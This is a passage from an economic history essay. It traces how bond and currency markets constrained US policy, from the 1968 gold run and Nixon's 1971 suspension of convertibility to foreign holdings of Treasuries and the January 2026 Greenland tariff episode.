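Private investors could not buy gold from the American Treasury, but many could buy it in London. A foreign central bank paid the Treasury $35.0875 an ounce, including a small charge, and moving the gold to London brought the total to about $35.20. If the London price rose above that, central banks could profit by buying gold from the Treasury and selling it in London. A high London price was also a public sign that investors doubted the official price.

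In 1961 the United States and seven European countries formed the Gold Pool to hold down the London price of gold. The Bank of England sold gold on the members' behalf when the price rose and bought it when the price fell, and the United States supplied half of what the Pool sold. The Pool gained a net $1.4 billion of gold from 1962 to 1965, then lost $3.7 billion between the end of 1965 and March 1968.

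Most of the damage followed Britain's devaluation of the pound in November 1967. Investors took the devaluation as a sign that the dollar could be next, although it might in principle have helped the dollar by raising its value against the pound. Bordo and colleagues found that the London gold price had been moving with the pound's forward rate since the 1964 sterling crisis, so a weaker outlook for the pound meant more demand for gold. In their account, inflationary American policy made the dollar vulnerable and the pound's devaluation set off the run.

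The pressure came mainly from private buyers who wanted to profit from a higher gold price or protect themselves against one, rather than from foreign governments. Gold Pool sales caused three-quarters of the fall in American gold reserves in the last quarter of 1967. Other official demand for American gold was not unusual, and was much smaller than France's in 1965. The run was therefore closer to market discipline than to financial coercion.

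By March 1968 the Pool was close to failure. On March 12 Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, reported that European central banks would back it with another $500 million and perhaps $500 million more, which would last only days at the current rate of loss. According to his memo in the World Gold Council's *Memoranda on the Gold Pool, 1968*, the Pool lost $372 million on March 14. At $35 an ounce, that was about 330 tonnes of gold. Rostow warned that the next day's loss might reach $1 billion.

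That night the United States asked Britain to close the London gold market, and the British government agreed at one in the morning, according to the World Gold Council's *H.M. Treasury Press Statement on the London Gold Market*. On 17 March the members dissolved the Pool and replaced it with a two-tier market, in which central banks still dealt with one another at $35 while supply and demand set the private price. Between the end of September and the end of March, the United States had lost about $2.4 billion of gold, nearly a fifth of its stock.

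Private investors could no longer drain American gold reserves directly. Foreign governments kept their right to convert dollars into gold, but Johnson's advisers had already agreed that, if the Europeans refused to cooperate, the United States would suspend conversion for them too, "at least temporarily", and accept a period of chaos in the markets. The advisers thought the chaos might push other governments into a settlement that suited the United States.

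### Did the run limit the war in Vietnam?

The run came as Johnson was deciding whether to send another 206,000 soldiers to Vietnam. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Forgotten Economic Crisis of '68*, the historian Robert Collins argued in 1996 that the economic crisis helped persuade Johnson to cap the escalation. If Collins is right, investors helped restrain a dominant state during a war, which is hard to reconcile with Grant and Keohane's claim about great powers.

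The best evidence for his argument comes from Johnson. On 26 March he told his generals that the fiscal situation was "abominable". He said that sending the troops and calling up 400,000 men would cost $15 billion and "would hurt the dollar and gold", according to notes in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968*. In his memoirs he wrote that monetary and budgetary problems were "constantly before us" when the government considered doing more in Vietnam.

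Troops and gold were connected largely through Congress. Since August 1967, Johnson had been asking for a 10% surcharge on income tax to reduce the budget deficit and inflation, but Congress would not pass it without deep cuts in domestic spending. Henry Fowler, the Treasury secretary, put the budget cost of the extra troops at about $10 billion in the next fiscal year. In WGBH's *Economic consequences of meeting the troop requests in 1968*, a 1981 interview, he recalled warning the task force reviewing the request that Johnson would need even higher taxes, further cuts to his social programmes, or both. More war spending abroad would also increase the payments deficit that worried holders of dollars.

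But the timing makes it less likely that the March run was the cause. On 4 March, ten days before the run's worst day, the task force advised sending 22,000 soldiers and making the rest depend on later events, according to *This Day In History*. The panic in mid-March came too late to influence that advice, but earlier concern about the dollar may have done so, since Fowler had given his warning on 28 February and the dollar had been under pressure since November.

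Johnson also had strong reasons besides gold to hold back. The Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam that began in January, had turned much of the American public against the war. On 22 March Clark Clifford, the defense secretary, said that people saw no victory ahead and that the military had no plan for one. On 25 March most of the "Wise Men", a group of former officials who advised Johnson, backed de-escalation after a State Department official told them that military victory was out of reach.

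At the same meeting where he complained about the dollar, Johnson said he "would give Westmoreland 206,000 men if he said he needed them", provided he could get them. But General William Westmoreland, the American commander, no longer insisted on so many, and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the military would settle for 13,500 support troops and some air squadrons. On 31 March Johnson announced a reduction in the bombing of North Vietnam (LBJ Presidential Library, 2025) and said he would not seek re-election.

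Fowler had good reason to remember the dollar as important, but he doubted that it was decisive. He concluded from Johnson's memoirs that better military news during March probably mattered more, though he said he had no way of knowing. The evidence suggests that financial pressure made a large escalation harder to afford when Johnson was already turning against it for other reasons. Without the gold run, Johnson would probably still have sent far fewer than 206,000 men. Even so, American troop numbers in Vietnam kept rising until 1969.

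The run had a clearer effect on taxes. Rostow reported on 12 March that the tax bill had become "absolutely critical" to European central bankers. In June, Congress passed the surcharge and a $6 billion spending cut. Holders of dollars cared about American deficits and inflation, which a tax increase could address whether or not the bombing continued.

### How Nixon ended the constraint

The tax increase temporarily eased the pressure on the dollar. According to Fowler, the United States ran a payments surplus in 1968 for the first time since 1957. The deficits returned in 1970 and 1971, now accompanied by unemployment near 6% and inflation above 5%. The United States had about $10 billion of gold left, and foreign governments held several times that amount in dollars.

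To keep its promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold, the government would have had to make dollars scarcer and more attractive, which meant higher interest rates, higher taxes or less spending abroad. Higher rates and taxes would have raised unemployment in the year before an election. Nixon met fifteen advisers at Camp David from 13 to 15 August 1971, and on the evening of the 15th he announced that he was suspending the exchange. He called the suspension temporary, but no president has reversed it.

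The plan had been prepared in advance. According to *The President, Policy Implementation, and the Short Road to Camp David*, a study of the decision, Nixon did little more than approve a recommendation presented in June 1969 by a group led by Paul Volcker, a Treasury under-secretary. The Economic History Society's *Ending Bretton Woods* also traces the plan to Volcker. It describes a more hesitant president, who readily accepted the domestic measures but feared floating the dollar and suspending convertibility. Since Johnson's advisers had been ready to do the same in 1968, the promise had probably restrained the United States only while keeping it required fairly little sacrifice.

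Nixon also put a 10% surcharge on imports, which gave other governments a reason to accept a lower dollar. They agreed to new fixed rates in December 1971, but by March 1973 the main currencies were floating. Governments that had helped the United States by holding on to their dollars lost more than France, which had taken gold at $35 an ounce.

In 1956, Britain considered it unthinkable to float the pound, partly because countries that kept their reserves in pounds could have moved them to dollars. Holders of dollars had no comparable alternative in 1971. The German and Japanese bond markets were much smaller, and neither government wanted foreigners to buy so much of its currency that its exports became expensive. Many of the largest holders of dollars also still depended on American troops. The United States therefore remained the issuer of the world's leading reserve currency even after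 it broke its main financial promise to foreign governments, which was to exchange their dollars for gold.

### Debts in dollars and a central bank that can buy them

Since 1971, a foreign government that no longer wants its dollars has had to sell them to someone else or spend them. Selling them may lower the dollar's exchange rate, but it does not take gold or foreign currency from the American government. The dollar privilege includes several other advantages, some of which other rich countries also have.

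Owing money in its own currency protects a government when that currency falls. Suppose a country owes $100 billion and its peso falls from 10 to 12.5 per dollar. Its debt rises from 1 trillion to 1.25 trillion pesos. If the dollar falls by the same amount, the American government still owes the same number of dollars and collects its taxes in dollars. Britain, Japan and Canada have the same protection because they also borrow mainly in their own currencies.

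The Federal Reserve can also buy Treasuries with newly created money, as the Bank of England bought gilts in 2022. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors who needed cash sold even Treasuries, and yields jumped for several days. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of them within about five weeks, and the market recovered. The Federal Reserve can do this with less risk to its currency than the Bank of England can, because so many people outside the United States want dollars.

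Much of this demand comes from other governments, which hold dollars to pay for imports, support their own currencies and help local banks that owe dollars. They keep many of those dollars in Treasuries, so the United States has a large group of buyers who are not mainly looking for the highest return. The Federal Reserve used swap lines in the 1960s to discourage foreigners from converting dollars into gold, but in the 2008 financial crisis it used them to supply foreign central banks with dollars. The amount outstanding rose above $500 billion. Governments that may need such help have a reason to stay on good terms with the United States.

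### How much do investors pay for safety?

Investors also accept a lower return on Treasuries because these bonds are safe and easy to sell. A bank can pledge them as security for a loan within minutes, and a fund can sell billions of dollars' worth without moving the price much. The return that investors give up in exchange is the convenience yield:

convenience yield = yield on a comparable bond without these qualities − yield on the Treasury

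If a comparable bond yields 4.7% and a Treasury yields 4%, the convenience yield is 0.7 percentage points. A comparable bond is hard to find, since a gap in yields may also reflect the risk of default.

Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen's *The Aggregate Demand for Treasury Debt* (2012) compares the gap between the yields of Treasuries and highly rated corporate bonds with the size of the government's debt relative to the economy, using data from most of a century. The gap was wider when Treasuries were scarcer. Changes in corporate default risk would not readily explain this pattern, but it makes sense if investors value the safety and liquidity of Treasuries and pay more for them when they are in short supply. The paper estimates that safety and liquidity lowered Treasury yields by an average of 0.73 percentage points from 1926 to 2008.

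On today's $31.5 trillion of Treasuries, a saving of that size would be worth about $230 billion a year. That figure is probably too high, because the paper's results imply that the premium shrinks as the supply of Treasuries grows, and debt held by the public rose from about 40% of GDP in 2008 to about 100% in 2025. The estimate also includes what American banks and funds pay for safety, so it doesn't show how much foreigners contribute.

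Du, Im and Schreger, in *The U.S. Treasury Premium* (2018), compared Treasuries with the bonds of other rich governments. An investor who buys a German bond can sign a contract that fixes the exchange rate for converting its future payments into dollars. Suppose the German bond yields 2.5% and the contract adds 1.7 points, so the investor earns 4.2% in dollars. If a Treasury of the same length yields 4%, the American government is borrowing 0.2 points more cheaply than the German government, measured in dollars.

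On five-year bonds, Du and colleagues found an average American advantage of about 0.21 percentage points before the 2008 financial crisis and as much as 0.9 during it. After the crisis, the advantage disappeared, with an average of −0.08. This is consistent with the earlier estimate, because Treasuries can be more convenient than corporate bonds without being more convenient than German government bonds.

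The comparison may understate the privilege. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and Lustig argue in *Foreign Safe Asset Demand and the Dollar Exchange Rate* (2021) that foreigners value safe dollar claims in particular. A German bond with its payments converted into dollars is close to such a claim, so investors may accept a lower return on it too. The gap in returns between it and a Treasury would then show only the Treasury's extra value. If they are right, the dollar may still let the United States borrow cheaply even when its bonds have no advantage over converted German ones.

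These studies predate April 2025, when Treasuries and the dollar fell together after the United States announced new tariffs. Yields since then are hard to interpret without the same kind of adjustment. Treasuries still paid much more than German bonds in August 2026, but investors may have expected higher inflation in the United States or a falling dollar, so the raw gap does not prove that the convenience yield has gone. Still, the premium on longer Treasuries is probably smaller than before 2008, given the growth of the debt and the results of Du and colleagues.

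### Higher returns on foreign assets

The United States has also tended to earn more on what it owns abroad than it pays on what it owes. Suppose Americans own $100 of foreign assets that return 5% a year and foreigners own $150 of American assets that return 3%. Americans receive $5 and pay $4.50, so they gain $0.50 a year even though they owe more than they own.

Gourinchas and Rey, in *From World Banker to World Venture Capitalist* (2007), estimated the market value of American foreign assets and liabilities from 1952 to 2004. They found that Americans earned about two percentage points a year more on their foreign assets than foreigners earned on American ones, and more than three points after fixed exchange rates ended in 1973. Part of the gap arose because foreigners held a lot of safe American debt, while Americans bought shares and businesses abroad. But they found that Americans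 also earned more within each type of asset.

Curcuru, Dvorak and Warnock, in *Cross-Border Returns Differentials* (2008), disputed the size of the gap. Official statisticians revise the figures for holdings and payments at different times, and combining the revised series can make returns look higher than they were. With the original data, the gap was much smaller, and for shares and bonds alone it was close to zero. The higher estimates are therefore an uncertain guide to how much the United States can borrow. Most of the income goes to American companies and investors, so the government benefits only indirectly, through taxes and a smaller national need for foreign money.

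### Why a crisis usually makes American borrowing cheaper

In a crisis, investors sell risky assets and buy safe ones such as Treasuries, which lowers Treasury yields. Banks and companies outside the United States that have borrowed dollars need them to repay their debts, which pushes the dollar up. Investors also expect the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates in a slump, which lowers yields further. German yields often fall in a crisis for the same reason, so only part of the drop in Treasury yields comes from the privilege of issuing the dollar.

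Demand for dollars and Treasury bonds can rise in a crisis even when the United States caused it. Losses on American mortgages were at the centre of the 2008 crisis, yet the ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 3.7% just before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September to little more than 2% at the end of December. The dollar also rose against most currencies that autumn. In August 2011, after a dispute in Congress had brought the government close to default, the rating agency Standard & Poor's took away the country's top credit rating. On the next trading day the ten-year yield dropped from about 2.6% to 2.4%, because investors were frightened about the world economy and bought Treasuries despite the downgrade.

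In 2022, Britain's tax cuts alarmed investors and raised the government's borrowing costs. But if an American policy frightens investors into buying Treasuries, the US government can borrow more cheaply, at least for a while. Share prices, jobs and credit for riskier borrowers may still suffer, so voters and companies can put pressure on the government even when its lenders do not.

The effect depends on what investors fear. A bank failure or a recession usually makes them want Treasuries. Fear of inflation does not, because inflation reduces what a bond's fixed dollar payments can buy, and neither does fear that the American government will treat its foreign creditors badly.

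### What the shield does not cover

Inflation is the most important limit on this protection. A government that can create dollars can always make its payments, but it cannot guarantee what those dollars will buy. Annual US consumer price inflation was 6% in early 1970 and more than 14% in early 1980, while gold went from $35 an ounce to over $800, according to the Fraser Institute's *Learn from 'Nixon shock'*. The end of convertibility in August 1971 removed a reason to keep inflation down, but it was not the only cause. The Federal Reserve had already been expanding the money supply, and oil prices soared twice during the decade.

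Lenders who had bought long-term bonds at 6% lost purchasing power every year that inflation exceeded that rate. They demanded higher yields on new bonds, and in 1981 the ten-year Treasury yield rose above 15%. By then Volcker, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, had raised short-term interest rates to nearly 20% to bring inflation down, and a deep recession followed. Investors had not been able to force the United States to honour its promise of gold, but they could still make it pay higher interest to compensate them for inflation.

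A falling currency can also force a government to change policy, even when it has no fixed exchange rate to defend. The dollar fell steeply in 1978, which added to inflation. On 1 November the Carter administration announced measures to support it. The Federal Reserve raised its main lending rate by one percentage point, and the Treasury prepared to borrow German marks and Swiss francs to buy dollars, so for a time the United States was again borrowing in currencies it could not create.

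Supplying the world with safe assets also has disadvantages for the United States. Foreign demand for dollars raises the exchange rate, which hurts American exporters and their workers. In a global crisis, the foreign shares and businesses that Americans own lose value, while the Treasuries that foreigners own gain value. Gourinchas, Rey and Govillot call this America's "exorbitant duty", because the United States in effect insures the rest of the world against crises. A version of Triffin's dilemma also still applies, even though the dollar is no longer tied to gold. Demand for safe bonds grows with the world economy, but if the United States issues too many, investors may stop regarding them as safe.

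Bordo and colleagues doubt that the original dilemma doomed Bretton Woods. The Gold Pool accumulated gold in some years even as the world's dollar holdings grew, and they think the system might have developed very differently if the United States had kept inflation low. On that view, the dollar's role depends more on how the United States behaves than on how much it borrows.

The United States could also lose the role, as Britain did. Britain came out of the Second World War owing £3.7 billion in sterling, mostly to countries in its empire. When it made the pound convertible into dollars in July 1947, holders sold so quickly that it had to suspend convertibility after five weeks. It devalued the pound in 1949 and again in 1967. Sterling still made up about a quarter of the world's foreign exchange reserves just before the second devaluation, according to IMF figures that Bordo and colleagues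 cite. The decline took decades, and holders of pounds had a larger and more trusted currency to move into during that time. In 1976, with sterling falling again, Britain had to accept spending cuts to get a $3.9 billion loan from the IMF.

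## Can foreign creditors use their holdings against the United States?

Foreigners owned $9.3 trillion of Treasuries at the end of June 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities*. Governments and central banks held about $3.8 trillion of that. They can no longer demand gold for their dollars, but a government that owns hundreds of billions of dollars of Treasuries might still harm the United States by selling them, or win concessions by threatening to. Economists and political scientists have argued about this since the mid-2000s. The question became practical in January 2026, when President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland.

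### The case that creditors hold a weapon

In *Sovereign Wealth and Sovereign Power* (2008), Brad Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, took Suez as a warning to the United States. He thought the country was in some ways in a worse position than Britain had been. Britain had a small current account surplus in 1956, and its main creditor was a close ally. The United States had a current account deficit of $750 billion in 2007, or 5.5% of GDP, and relied on China, Russia and the Gulf states to finance it.

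His argument uses an idea from Joseph Nye and Robert Keohane. When two countries both gain from a relationship, the one that would lose less by ending it can threaten to do so. This had usually favoured the country that issued a reserve currency, because smaller countries needed the reserves to protect themselves in a crisis. But by 2008 many central banks owned far more dollars than they needed for protection, so they could stop buying, or even sell some, without risking their own finances.

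Selling everything, the so-called nuclear option, was only the most extreme thing a creditor could do. Setser also described milder steps:

- sell riskier American assets and buy safer ones, which would disrupt part of the market without moving the exchange rate;
- go on buying dollars to hold down its own currency, but exchange them for euros;
- stop buying foreign currency altogether.

China's government, state banks and sovereign fund added about $600 billion to their foreign assets in 2007, so China could have removed a very large buyer from the market just by stopping its purchases. The United States likewise put pressure on Britain in 1956 by withholding help rather than by selling pounds.

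The effect of foreign central banks selling dollars depends largely on how private investors respond. Alan Greenspan, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that if central banks switched from dollars to euros, private buyers would make up for the lost demand and American interest rates would rise by less than half a percentage point. Setser thought private investors might copy the central banks instead. In that case, a small Chinese sale during a confrontation over Taiwan could raise yields sharply, because traders would expect larger sales to follow. American officials who foresaw this might avoid provoking China even if no one made a threat. This is probably the most plausible version of the argument, but also the hardest to test, because policies that officials never propose leave little evidence.

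Setser did not claim that an attack was likely. He also acknowledged that the United States, unlike Britain in 1956, had no exchange rate to defend.

### Why using it would hurt the creditor

Lawrence Summers, a former American Treasury secretary, called the relationship between the United States and its foreign creditors a "balance of financial terror", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Suppose a government owns $1 trillion of Treasuries and sells $200 billion of them, and the price falls steadily by 5% during the sale. The government loses about $5 billion on the bonds it sells and $40 billion on those it keeps. A fund with $1 billion could sell everything and lose almost nothing, because its sale would hardly move the price. A creditor large enough to threaten the United States would therefore lose a lot of money by selling. If the government then converts the proceeds into its own currency,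 that currency rises and its exporters lose customers.

Setser argued that China would lose money on its foreign holdings anyway. If the renminbi was undervalued by a third, holdings of $3 trillion would eventually lose about $1 trillion in renminbi terms, and every further purchase would add to the loss, so China would have lost less by stopping early. But governments often prefer a large loss later to a smaller one now, and Setser accepted that the balance between the United States and its creditors had so far constrained the creditors much more obviously.

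Daniel Drezner's *Bad Debts* (2009) argues that a country with plenty of capital can resist pressure from others because it does not need their loans, but that using financial power to force another great power to change its policy is much harder. His testimony to a congressional commission, *U.S. Debt to China* (2010), found that China's lending had not appreciably changed American policy towards Taiwan, Iran or naval surveillance. At most, it had softened American language on human rights and delayed a presidential meeting with the Dalai Lama. A great power that expects more disputes with the same creditor has good reason not to give in, because a concession invites further demands. Weak states are easier to influence. In 2007 China bought $300 million of Costa Rican bonds and gave $150 million in aid, and Costa Rica switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing.

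Drezner estimated that a 10% rise in the renminbi would cost China about 3% of its GDP in book losses on its reserves. A government preparing for war might accept such a loss. It might even want to sell its US bonds beforehand, because the United States could freeze them, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022. But it would be selling to protect itself, and afterward it could no longer use the threat of a sale to put pressure on the United States.

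Events since 2009 mostly support Drezner. Mainland China's recorded holdings of Treasuries have fallen by about half since 2013, to $633 billion in June 2026. Over that time the United States has had no funding crisis and has made no obvious concession in response. The true fall is probably smaller, because China has moved some of its holdings to custodians (firms that keep securities for their owners) outside the United States.

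### Russia's proposal to China in 2008

The best-known report of a planned creditor attack concerns Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies the American government had set up to support mortgage lending. The government did not formally guarantee their bonds, known as agency bonds, but investors assumed it would back them. By the summer of 2008, both were in serious financial trouble.

Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary at the time, wrote in his memoir that he learned while in Beijing for the Olympic Games that Russian officials had made a "top-level approach" to the Chinese, suggesting that both countries sell large amounts of agency bonds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Paulson's 'On the Brink'*. The sales were meant to force the American government to use its emergency powers to prop up the two companies. Paulson says that China declined. The Kremlin denied making the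 proposal, Raw Story (2010) reported.

Russia and China both sold agency bonds in 2008. Steil and Walker, in *The Dangers of Debt*, put Russia's sales at $170 billion for the year and China's at nearly $50 billion between June and December. The gap between yields on agency bonds and on Treasuries widened sharply. American financial firms had used agency bonds as collateral for short-term loans, so they had to find more collateral just as credit was drying up. In September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Steil and Walker conclude that the episode showed the danger of depending on foreign governments for loans.

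The episode is weaker evidence of coercion than it looks. Any worried owner of agency bonds had reason to sell them that summer, so Russia's sales do not show that it was carrying out a plan. The alleged demand, that the government stand behind the debt, was one an ordinary bondholder would have made, and American banks and funds that owned agency bonds wanted the same thing. In a later article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Setser called Drezner's argument that China's influence had not been decisive a fair one. He added that the Federal Reserve was able to replace the lost Chinese demand by buying agency bonds itself, though the Treasury still had to provide capital to cover the companies' mortgage losses. At most, foreign creditors hastened a rescue that the American government had strong domestic reasons to carry out.

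### The Greenland tariffs of January 2026

Trump had talked since 2019 of acquiring Greenland, a self-governing territory of the Kingdom of Denmark. On 17 January 2026 he announced a 10% tariff on all goods from Denmark, Norway, Sweden, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Finland. It would start on 1 February, rise to 25% on 1 June and stay until the parties agreed on the "complete and total purchase of Greenland". *America's 'Achilles Heel' of national debt is exposed* (Pringle, 2026) quotes a note that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank sent to clients two days later. Reid described the United States' "twin deficits", in the government's budget and the current account, as its main weakness. He wrote that the country might hold the economic cards, but not "all the funding cards".

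Analysts at Deutsche Bank and the Dutch bank ING said Europeans owned about $8 trillion of American assets, which could give Europe leverage. *The U.S. has ‘escalation dominance’ in a debt war* (Ma, 2026) describes these assets as stocks and bonds, including $3.6 trillion of Treasuries.

When American markets reopened on Tuesday 20 January after Monday's public holiday, the S&P 500 share index fell by about 2%. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from about 4.24% to 4.29%, and the dollar fell by a little under 1% against the euro. Investors usually buy Treasuries and dollars when shares fall sharply, so the fall in all three suggested that some investors were worried about the United States itself. However, Japanese government bonds also fell steeply that day because of Japan's budget plans, and this pushed up yields in other countries. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, blamed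 Japan for the rise in American yields.

The same day, AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund for teachers and academics, said it would sell its Treasuries, worth about $100 million, by the end of the month. It cited weak American public finances, and said the dispute was not the direct cause but had not made the decision any harder. Bessent dismissed Denmark's investment in Treasuries as "irrelevant". He was right about the amount, since $100 million was about a thousandth of one percent of foreign-held Treasuries. But a small sale can matter if larger investors take it as a signal, the reaction Setser had described.

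On 21 January Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he wanted immediate negotiations over Greenland and would not use force. Later that day he met Mark Rutte, the secretary-general of NATO, announced "the framework of a future deal" and cancelled the tariffs he had threatened four days earlier.

### Why did Trump drop the tariffs?

The timing is consistent with Trump responding to markets. He cancelled the tariffs one day after the sell-off, and in his Davos speech he complained that the dispute over Greenland, which he called "Iceland," had cost the stock market money. He had also paused most of his "Liberation Day" tariffs in April 2025 after a much more alarming week in the bond market.

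But the pressure from lenders in January was slight. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.05 percentage points, and part of that rise came from Japan. The British yield rose about nine times as much on the Monday after the 2022 tax cuts. The fall in American share prices was more serious. It would have hurt shareholders and worried a president who follows the stock market closely, but it did not make the government's debt much harder to finance. If markets influenced Trump, the fall in share prices probably mattered more than the rise in yields.

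European governments were also preparing to retaliate. According to Pringle, the European Union could have imposed tariffs on about $100 billion of American goods. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted it to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets the EU restrict a foreign country's companies, investments and access to public contracts when that country tries to force a change in European policy. Applying it takes several steps, and Goldman Sachs analysts noted that starting the process would leave time for negotiation. The instrument could not have hurt the United States by 21 January, but investors could foresee a trade war. Some of the fall in share prices may have reflected that fear, so it is hard to treat market pressure and the threat of retaliation as separate explanations.

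The meeting with Rutte explains how Trump retreated better than it explains why. Rutte could offer him almost nothing that the United States did not already have, except something to announce. According to The Citizen's *Trump touts ‘total access’ Greenland deal*, a source familiar with the talks said the two men had agreed on further discussions to update a 1951 defence agreement and keep Chinese and Russian investment out of Greenland. Politis' *Trump Backs Off Tariffs, Announces Greenland–Arctic Deal* reported a NATO spokesperson's statement that Rutte had proposed no compromise on sovereignty. The German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale* points out that Rutte had little or no power over the matters in dispute, and that the 1951 agreement already gave American forces wide access to the island.

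This suggests that Trump already wanted a way out when he met Rutte, because of some mixture of falling shares, expected retaliation and the danger to NATO. Four days of events are too few to show how much each factor mattered. The episode also does not count as creditors using their holdings against the United States, because no European government announced a sale of Treasuries or formally threatened one. The selling that did occur was market discipline, and it did not stop as soon as Trump gave way. Two days later, Ma reported that the dollar was still falling.

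European holdings do not seem to have fallen much either. The Treasury lists three of the eight threatened countries separately, Britain, France and Norway, and their recorded holdings rose by a combined $39 billion in January. However, month-end figures would miss a sale that was reversed within the month, and they record where investors keep their bonds, which is often not where they live.

### What the September agreement settled

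After Trump dropped the tariffs, months of talks over Greenland led to an agreement that he, Danish prime minister Mette Frederiksen and Greenlandic prime minister Jens-Frederik Nielsen signed in New York on 22 September 2026. Four days earlier, Trump had written that it gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland". Denmark and Greenland replied that the agreement respected their sovereignty, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, Denmark and Greenland reach security deal over Arctic island*.

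The text is closer to the Danish description. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms the kingdom's sovereignty and the Greenlandic people's right to self-determination. The United States may expand Pituffik, its one existing base, and open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig once the parties have agreed on the details. It may also establish areas elsewhere, but the wording on these is less clear. According to The Dispute Index's *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026), a senior American official said that Denmark and Greenland would be consulted about new installations but could not veto them. The article on defence areas requires the parties to settle "implementation details based on mutual agreement". If they do not agree within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.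 The article has no provision for a disagreement between the ministers.

The United States did gain something from the new agreement. The 1951 agreement lasts only as long as the North Atlantic Treaty. The new one has no end date and would still apply if Greenland became independent, according to ABC News' *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (2026). It also bars countries outside NATO from setting up military installations in Greenland unless the parties agree otherwise. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and Denmark's followed on 19 November by 109 to none. A week later Trump told reporters, "we got Greenland", which Danish officials called inaccurate, according to Percival's *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim* (2026).

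Trump's January retreat, whatever its cause, ended the tariff threat but not the pressure on Denmark. He did not get the purchase he had demanded, but Denmark and Greenland still spent most of the year negotiating under pressure from his earlier threats. Nielsen recalled an elderly woman so frightened that she cried when she saw him.

### Who owns the debt, and who could order a sale?

Private investors own most of Europe's $8 trillion of American assets, so European governments could not have sold that portion. Pension funds have a duty to their members, and insurers need assets to match their promises to policyholders. Ma cites Michael Brown, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, who notes that European firms also hold many American assets as collateral or as a place to keep cash, and could not easily do without them. Brown thought it would be nearly impossible for a government to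 order private holders to sell, and that a "buyer's strike" at auctions of new Treasuries would be more practical but still difficult. ING's economists thought the EU could do little beyond making European assets more attractive.

Norway was a partial exception among the eight threatened countries because its government owns a very large sovereign wealth fund. Norwegian investors of all kinds held $219 billion of Treasuries at the end of January, about 2% of the foreign total.

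Europe would also have risked retaliation. Jonas Goltermann of Capital Economics, a research firm, argued that the United States had "escalation dominance", meaning it could do more harm than Europe at each stage of a financial conflict. American investors own many European government bonds and could sell them in return. European banks need dollars, and in a crisis they depend on the Federal Reserve's swap lines to get them. Summers's balance of terror therefore seems to tilt towards the United States in this case, at least while the Federal Reserve's help remains valuable and Europeans believe they might lose it.

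The Treasury's figures for the year to June 2026 show that foreign governments were becoming less important among the holders of American debt.

| Holder | June 2025 ($ billion) | June 2026 ($ billion) | Change ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1,155 | 1,117 | −38 |
| Britain | 856 | 940 | +84 |
| Mainland China | 731 | 633 | −98 |
| Belgium | 430 | 483 | +52 |
| Canada | 439 | 460 | +21 |
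| All foreign holders | 9,094 | 9,299 | +205 |
| of which governments and central banks | 3,893 | 3,778 | −114 |
| of which everyone else | 5,201 | 5,521 | +320 |

Britain and Belgium rank so high partly because investors from elsewhere keep bonds with custodians there. China's reserve managers do this too, so some of their bonds appear in the American figures as private European holdings. Part of the reported decline in China's holdings may therefore come from moving bonds to these custodians rather than selling them.

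### Is foreign demand weakening?

Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, thinks foreign officials are diversifying away from American debt. Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, thinks foreign demand for it is sound. The table gives some support to both views, since official holdings fell by about 3% over the year while other foreigners' holdings grew by about 6%.

Setser now doubts that official reserves adequately capture the dollars governments control. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), he and Alex Etra, a strategist at Vanda Research, observe that the world's dollar reserves have hardly changed in ten years. Governments have instead built up dollars in other institutions they own or influence. China's state banks report $3.3 trillion of foreign assets, almost as much as the central bank. About 70% of the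 commercial banks' offshore foreign-currency assets are in dollars, compared with 55% of China's official reserves in 2019, the last year for which it disclosed the share. Japan's public pension fund has $986 billion of foreign assets, up from about $400 billion in 2014. South Korea's national pension service has more foreign assets than the country's central bank has reserves.

If Setser and Etra are right, a fall in official reserves is weak evidence that governments are leaving the dollar. But where governments hold their dollars affects how they could use them as a weapon. A central bank can sell Treasuries on a minister's order. A state bank has borrowed many of the dollars it lends, so it would still owe them after selling its assets, and a pension fund that sold at a loss would have less to pay pensioners. Governments can still steer these institutions more easily than they can steer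 a private fund in Copenhagen. Taiwan's central bank, for example, manages its currency partly by influencing how much life insurers hedge against a fall in the dollar.

These institutions also buy shares, corporate bonds and foreign loans, so their demand for dollars does not guarantee demand for Treasuries. Total foreign holdings of Treasuries rose by only about 2% in the year to June, much more slowly than the debt, so Americans are financing a growing share of it. The totals also do not measure how willing foreigners are to lend, since some may be keeping their Treasuries only because they pay much more than German or Japanese bonds.

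Large creditors also sell for reasons unrelated to American policy. In late July and early August 2026, Japan sold close to $100 billion from its foreign currency reserves to try to support the yen. That was about a thousand times the value of AkademikerPension's Treasuries.

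## Did markets change American policy in 2025 and 2026?

Bond investors probably pushed Trump into suspending most of his new tariffs in April 2025, a week after he announced them. They had much less to do with the agreement he signed with Iran in June 2026, when the world was running short of oil. When Treasury yields reached a 24-year high in October 2026, the government changed how it managed its debt but did not borrow less.

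### The tariffs of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country, with much higher rates for dozens of them. The plan would have raised the average American tariff above 25%, according to *Why bond yields, not crashing stocks, were the 'pain point'* (Tully, 2025).

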